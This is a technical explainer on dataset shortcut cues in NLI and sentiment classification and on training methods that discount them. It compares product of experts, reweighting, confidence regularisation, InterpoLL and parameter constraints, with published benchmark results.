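Schwartz and Stanovsky use a training set of four phrases to show why balancing single words isn't enough:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still get every example right by memorising the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it would have to guess the label when "good" appears alone.

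Balancing word pairs too can remove information that a classifier needs to learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the exclusive-or function (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Correct label | Extra label needed to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

For XOR, the correctly labeled examples are already balanced for each input taken alone, and a model can learn the function from them. To balance pairs of inputs as well, every combination must also appear with the wrong label, which leaves no information about XOR in the data.

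In real text, a writer can balance word pairs without adding wrong labels, for example by balancing "very good" with "not very good" and a negative label. But then combinations of three words predict the label, and balancing those requires longer sentences. If the process continues up to the length of the longest text in the dataset, each complete text must appear equally often with every label, and nothing remains to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level would remove all the misleading correlations and keep the useful ones.

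In Serrano and colleagues' experiment, balancing single words made word pairs more predictive, which supports the first half of the argument. Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which researchers filter datasets against current models and larger models soon solve them. On HellaSwag, a filtered dataset of commonsense questions, the best score rose from 47% at release to 93%.

Partial balancing is still an option. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that removing some misleading correlations can help models generalise and make training more efficient, citing AFLite and *Dataset Cartography* as evidence. Training on the ambiguous third of SNLI led to better results on NLI Diagnostics than training on the full dataset, even though that third still contains words significantly correlated with labels. The XOR example is a reason to stop before balancing every combination, but a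 developer can still balance "sleeping" or "Spielberg" and then check whether word pairs containing it have become stronger cues.

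## Training a classifier to discount the cues

A developer can also change how much the classifier learns from each example without changing the data. Usually, the developer first trains a weak model that sees only the cue, then trains the main model with a loss that reduces the influence of examples the weak model already gets right. For SNLI, the weak model is usually a hypothesis-only classifier, while the main model sees both the premise and the hypothesis.

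### Product of experts

The best-known version, product of experts, adds the two models' log-probabilities during training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, write the combined prediction as:

combined = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Here *p* is the main model's list of label probabilities and *b* is the weak model's. The formula amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training computes the loss from the combined prediction but updates only the main model. At test time, the main model runs alone.

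Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap" and the correct label is contradiction. The weak model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model gives each label one third. The combined prediction is then 90% contradiction. How much the example raises the main model's score for the correct label depends on the size of the gradient on that score, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the label. Ordinary training would give 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Using the combined prediction gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, about 15% as large.

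Exceptions to the cue produce a larger gradient than in ordinary training. If "Nobody is in the street" follows from a premise about an empty street, the weak model might give the correct label, entailment, a probability of only 0.05. The gradient for an undecided main model is then 0.95, about 1.4 times the ordinary value. The main model must rate entailment more than 18 times as likely as contradiction before the combined prediction favours entailment over contradiction.

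He, Zha and Wang (2019) show in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* that the gradient is zero when the weak model assigns the correct label a probability of 1, and is the same as in ordinary training when it assigns all labels equal probability.

The formula assumes that, once the label is known, the cue is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by adding two tokens to MultiNLI hypotheses. The first usually indicated the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. The weak model received only the first token. When the second token marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the weak model's influence. It gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model. Letting the main model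 learn how much weight to give the weak model on each example raised the average to 34.5%.

### Reweighting and confidence regularisation

A simpler method multiplies each example's ordinary loss by 1 − *b*, where *b* is now the weak model's probability for the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) use the weight (1 − *b*)^γ in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* and call the resulting loss *debiased focal loss*. They set γ to 2 by default, and higher values discount the easy examples more.

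Reweighting works badly for a cue that only rules a label out. Clark and colleagues tested this with a token that matched the correct label 3% of the time. The weak model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the examples all had nearly the same weight. On test data with random tokens, reweighting scored 70.4%, against 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for product of experts.

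Confidence regularisation keeps every example at full weight but makes the target less certain. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) first train a teacher model in the ordinary way. They raise each of its label probabilities to the power 1 − *b*, rescale them to add up to 1, and train the main model to reproduce the result. The main model still learns the right label from an easy example, but with less confidence.

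The table compares the methods on a three-label example. The gradient is calculated for a main model that gives each label equal probability, and the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 98%.

| Weak model's probability for the correct label | Product of experts, gradient compared with ordinary training | Weight, 1 − *b* | Weight, (1 − *b*)² | Target under confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
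| 0.9 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 135% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 97% |

Product of experts and simple reweighting weight these examples in the same proportions at the start of training. They diverge later because product of experts also depends on the main model's predictions. If the weak model gives the correct label 90% but the main model puts 80% on one wrong label and 10% on each of the other two, the gradient recovers to 37% of its ordinary size under product of experts but stays at 10% under reweighting.

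### Early results on SNLI and MultiNLI

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both of their methods on SNLI with a hypothesis-only weak model. The last column is calculated from the other two scores, using the easy subset's share of the test set, which is about 67%.

| Main model | Training | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | SNLI, easy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 95% |
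| BERT | product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 94% |
| BERT | debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 93% |
| InferSent | ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% | 92% |
| InferSent | product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| InferSent | debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% | 74% |

BERT gained about as much accuracy on hard examples as it lost on easy ones, but there were twice as many easy examples, so its overall accuracy fell. Debiased focal loss almost entirely closed InferSent's gap between easy and hard examples, mostly by lowering its accuracy on the easy ones by 18 points.

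Scores on the hard subset may also overstate how well these methods work, because words such as "nobody" tend to appear there with labels other than their usual ones. A main model that has learned to cancel out the weak model would score higher on this subset without comparing the sentences any better.

He et al. reported only overall accuracy for SNLI. With a hypothesis-only weak model, their version of product of experts lowered BERT from 90.8% to 89.8%, ESIM from 88.0% to 86.3% and DAM from 85.3% to 83.9%. Deleting every example the weak model got right lowered BERT much further, to 71.2%.

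The researchers also planted a cue by starting each hypothesis with the name of a label, which was often correct in training but random in the test set. When 90% of the training examples started with the correct label, models trained in the ordinary way lost about 20 points, while those trained to discount the hypothesis-only model lost about 5 at most. To build the hypothesis-only model, the researchers needed to know only that the cue was somewhere in the hypothesis, not which word it was.

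Utama and colleagues compared three methods on MultiNLI, again with a hypothesis-only weak model and BERT.

| Training | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Product of experts | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| Product with learned trust in the weak model | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.6% | 78.3% |

Confidence regularisation avoided the loss on ordinary data but gained half as much on the hard subset. To find out where product of experts loses accuracy, Utama and colleagues examined a model trained to resist the word-overlap cue. It did worse mainly on examples its weak model could solve. Putting the weak model back at test time restored the score on ordinary data, but also brought back the original poor performance on HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading.

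Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI, with word overlap as the cue to discount. Reweighting raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 69.2%, and product of experts raised it to 67.9%. Both lowered ordinary accuracy by about a point. They did not test SNLI or a hypothesis-only weak model.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, repeated the comparison with five training runs per method and added their own method, InterpoLL. It uses a small model to sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. When the main model trains on an example from the first group, InterpoLL mixes that example's internal representation with that of a random example from the second group with the same label. The added example makes up at most half of the mix. For example, InterpoLL mixes a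 contradiction that has an obvious cue with a contradiction that the small model got wrong.

| Training, BERT on MultiNLI | Ordinary | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

The older methods still helped on HANS but not on the stress tests, a broader set of altered examples. InterpoLL improved scores on both. It also helped larger models, raising the HANS score of the three-billion-parameter T5-3B from 78.9% to 84.5%.

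Korakakis and colleagues argue that reweighting mostly changes the final classification layer and can strengthen shortcut features deeper in the model. They cite *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), which reports this effect. A model can therefore rely less on a cue when it classifies text but still represent that cue clearly.

The most recent test on SNLI itself is less informative. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite its title, the paper reweights examples instead of combining predictions. Each example's weight depends on the weak model's confidence in its answer, whether or not that answer is right. An entailment example containing "nobody"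 would therefore lose as much weight as a contradiction example containing it, so the proportion of "nobody" examples labeled contradiction would not change.

Lower agreement is also not always better, since even a perfect classifier would agree with the weak model whenever the weak model was right. The paper gives the weak model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others, and reports no score for the hard subset. Its chart of accuracy against discount strength shows simulated results.

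### Why the design fits SST-2 poorly

An NLI model loses little it needs when training discounts what the hypothesis alone predicts. In SST-2, however, a weak model given only sentiment words would capture much of the task itself. Suppose it gives "terrific" a 95% chance of being positive. If the main model gives both labels equal probability for the one-word example "terrific", the combined prediction is still 95% positive, so training does little to teach the main model the word. At test time the weak model is removed, and the main model may not favor either label for "terrific".

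He and colleagues saw something similar on SNLI with a weak model that used the words in both sentences but not their order. It scored 81.2% by itself. Discounting it cut BERT's accuracy from 90.8% to 84.7%, DAM's from 85.3% to 62.6% and ESIM's from 88.0% to 62.3%. They suggest that the weak model had captured useful information about meaning, which the main models failed to learn.

Confidence regularisation also works poorly when the weak model is too accurate. Utama and colleagues tried it on question pairs from Quora, where word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly. Most of the softened targets were close to 50:50. Accuracy on duplicate questions fell from 88.4% to 85.0% with confidence regularisation and to 80.8% with product of experts. The best bag-of-words classifiers of 2013 also scored about 80% on SST-2.

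One could instead give the weak model only names and other words that express no opinion, but that requires a list of such words. Wang and colleagues tried the simpler step of masking, during training, the SST-2 words that annotators had confirmed as shortcuts. This changed the model's accuracy from 87.4% to 87.7% on Amazon kitchen reviews and from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews.

A small general-purpose weak model can be used without a list of cues, but it helped little when Korakakis and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on other sentiment data. Ordinary training scored 87.2%, a method using such a weak model scored 87.5%, and InterpoLL scored 90.1%.

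### Keeping words close to their pretrained meaning

Chew and colleagues don't use a weak model. They had found that training on SST-2 moves "spielberg" away from other surnames and towards words of praise, so they tried to limit such movement. A pretrained model has not seen the task's labels and should not yet associate the name with praise. They compared four ways to preserve its representations:

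- freeze the language model and train only the classification layer on top
- penalise changes in the representation of each word
- penalise changes in the model's parameters, by adding the sum of their squared changes to the loss
- freeze the language model but train a set of artificial prompt vectors along with the classification layer

The main test used Amazon reviews filtered so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. In the Jigsaw set of online comments, every training comment with "people" was toxic. The "biased" columns show accuracy on test data with the same pattern, and the "robust" columns show accuracy on unfiltered examples that contain one of the words.

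| Training, RoBERTa | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Word representations constrained | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Parameters constrained | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt vectors | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary, on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

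Constraining the parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely lowered accuracy on the biased data. This approach should suit sentiment better than a weak model, because the representation of "terrific" is already close to those of other words of praise before training and has to change only slightly.

However, the planted cues always matched the label, whereas natural cues such as "spielberg" have exceptions. Chew and colleagues used SST-2 only to study how words move and to find spurious ones. They didn't test whether these constraints make an SST-2 classifier more accurate, and they didn't test the method on NLI. The method also can't remove associations that the language model picked up in pretraining.

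### Choosing the cue and the strength

Methods that use a weak model discount only the cues that the weak model can detect. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model as the weak model on MultiNLI, BERT's HANS score went from 61.9% to 60.4%, so discounting hypothesis cues didn't make BERT less reliant on word overlap. Using two weak models, one for each cue, raised the HANS score to 68.0% and still improved the score on the hard subset by 1.1 points.

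He et al. got a different result. Their hypothesis-only weak model greatly improved BERT's performance on HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. But they trained this BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary BERT for only four, which may explain part of the gain.

Mislabelled examples are another risk. If a contradiction containing "nobody" is mislabelled as neutral, the weak model will give that label a low probability, and the example will look like a useful exception to the cue. If that probability, *b*, is 0.1, the example gets nine times the weight of a correctly labelled example with *b* at 0.9 under simple reweighting, and 81 times under debiased focal loss. Such errors are hard to filter out because most of SNLI's training labels were never checked by a second worker.

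Finally, researchers have to choose how strongly to discount the cue, and choosing this on the challenge set overstates the gain. With γ, which controls the strength of the discount, at its default of 2, debiased focal loss improved BERT's HANS score by 7.4 points. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of γ and kept the one that did best on HANS, the improvement grew to 10.1 points, but ordinary accuracy fell by another 1.2 points. They did this to match Clark and colleagues, who had tuned one of their own methods on the test sets and acknowledged this as an important caveat.

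For SNLI, a developer can avoid this by running a hypothesis-only classifier on the development set, choosing the strength on the examples it gets wrong, and scoring the official hard subset only once.
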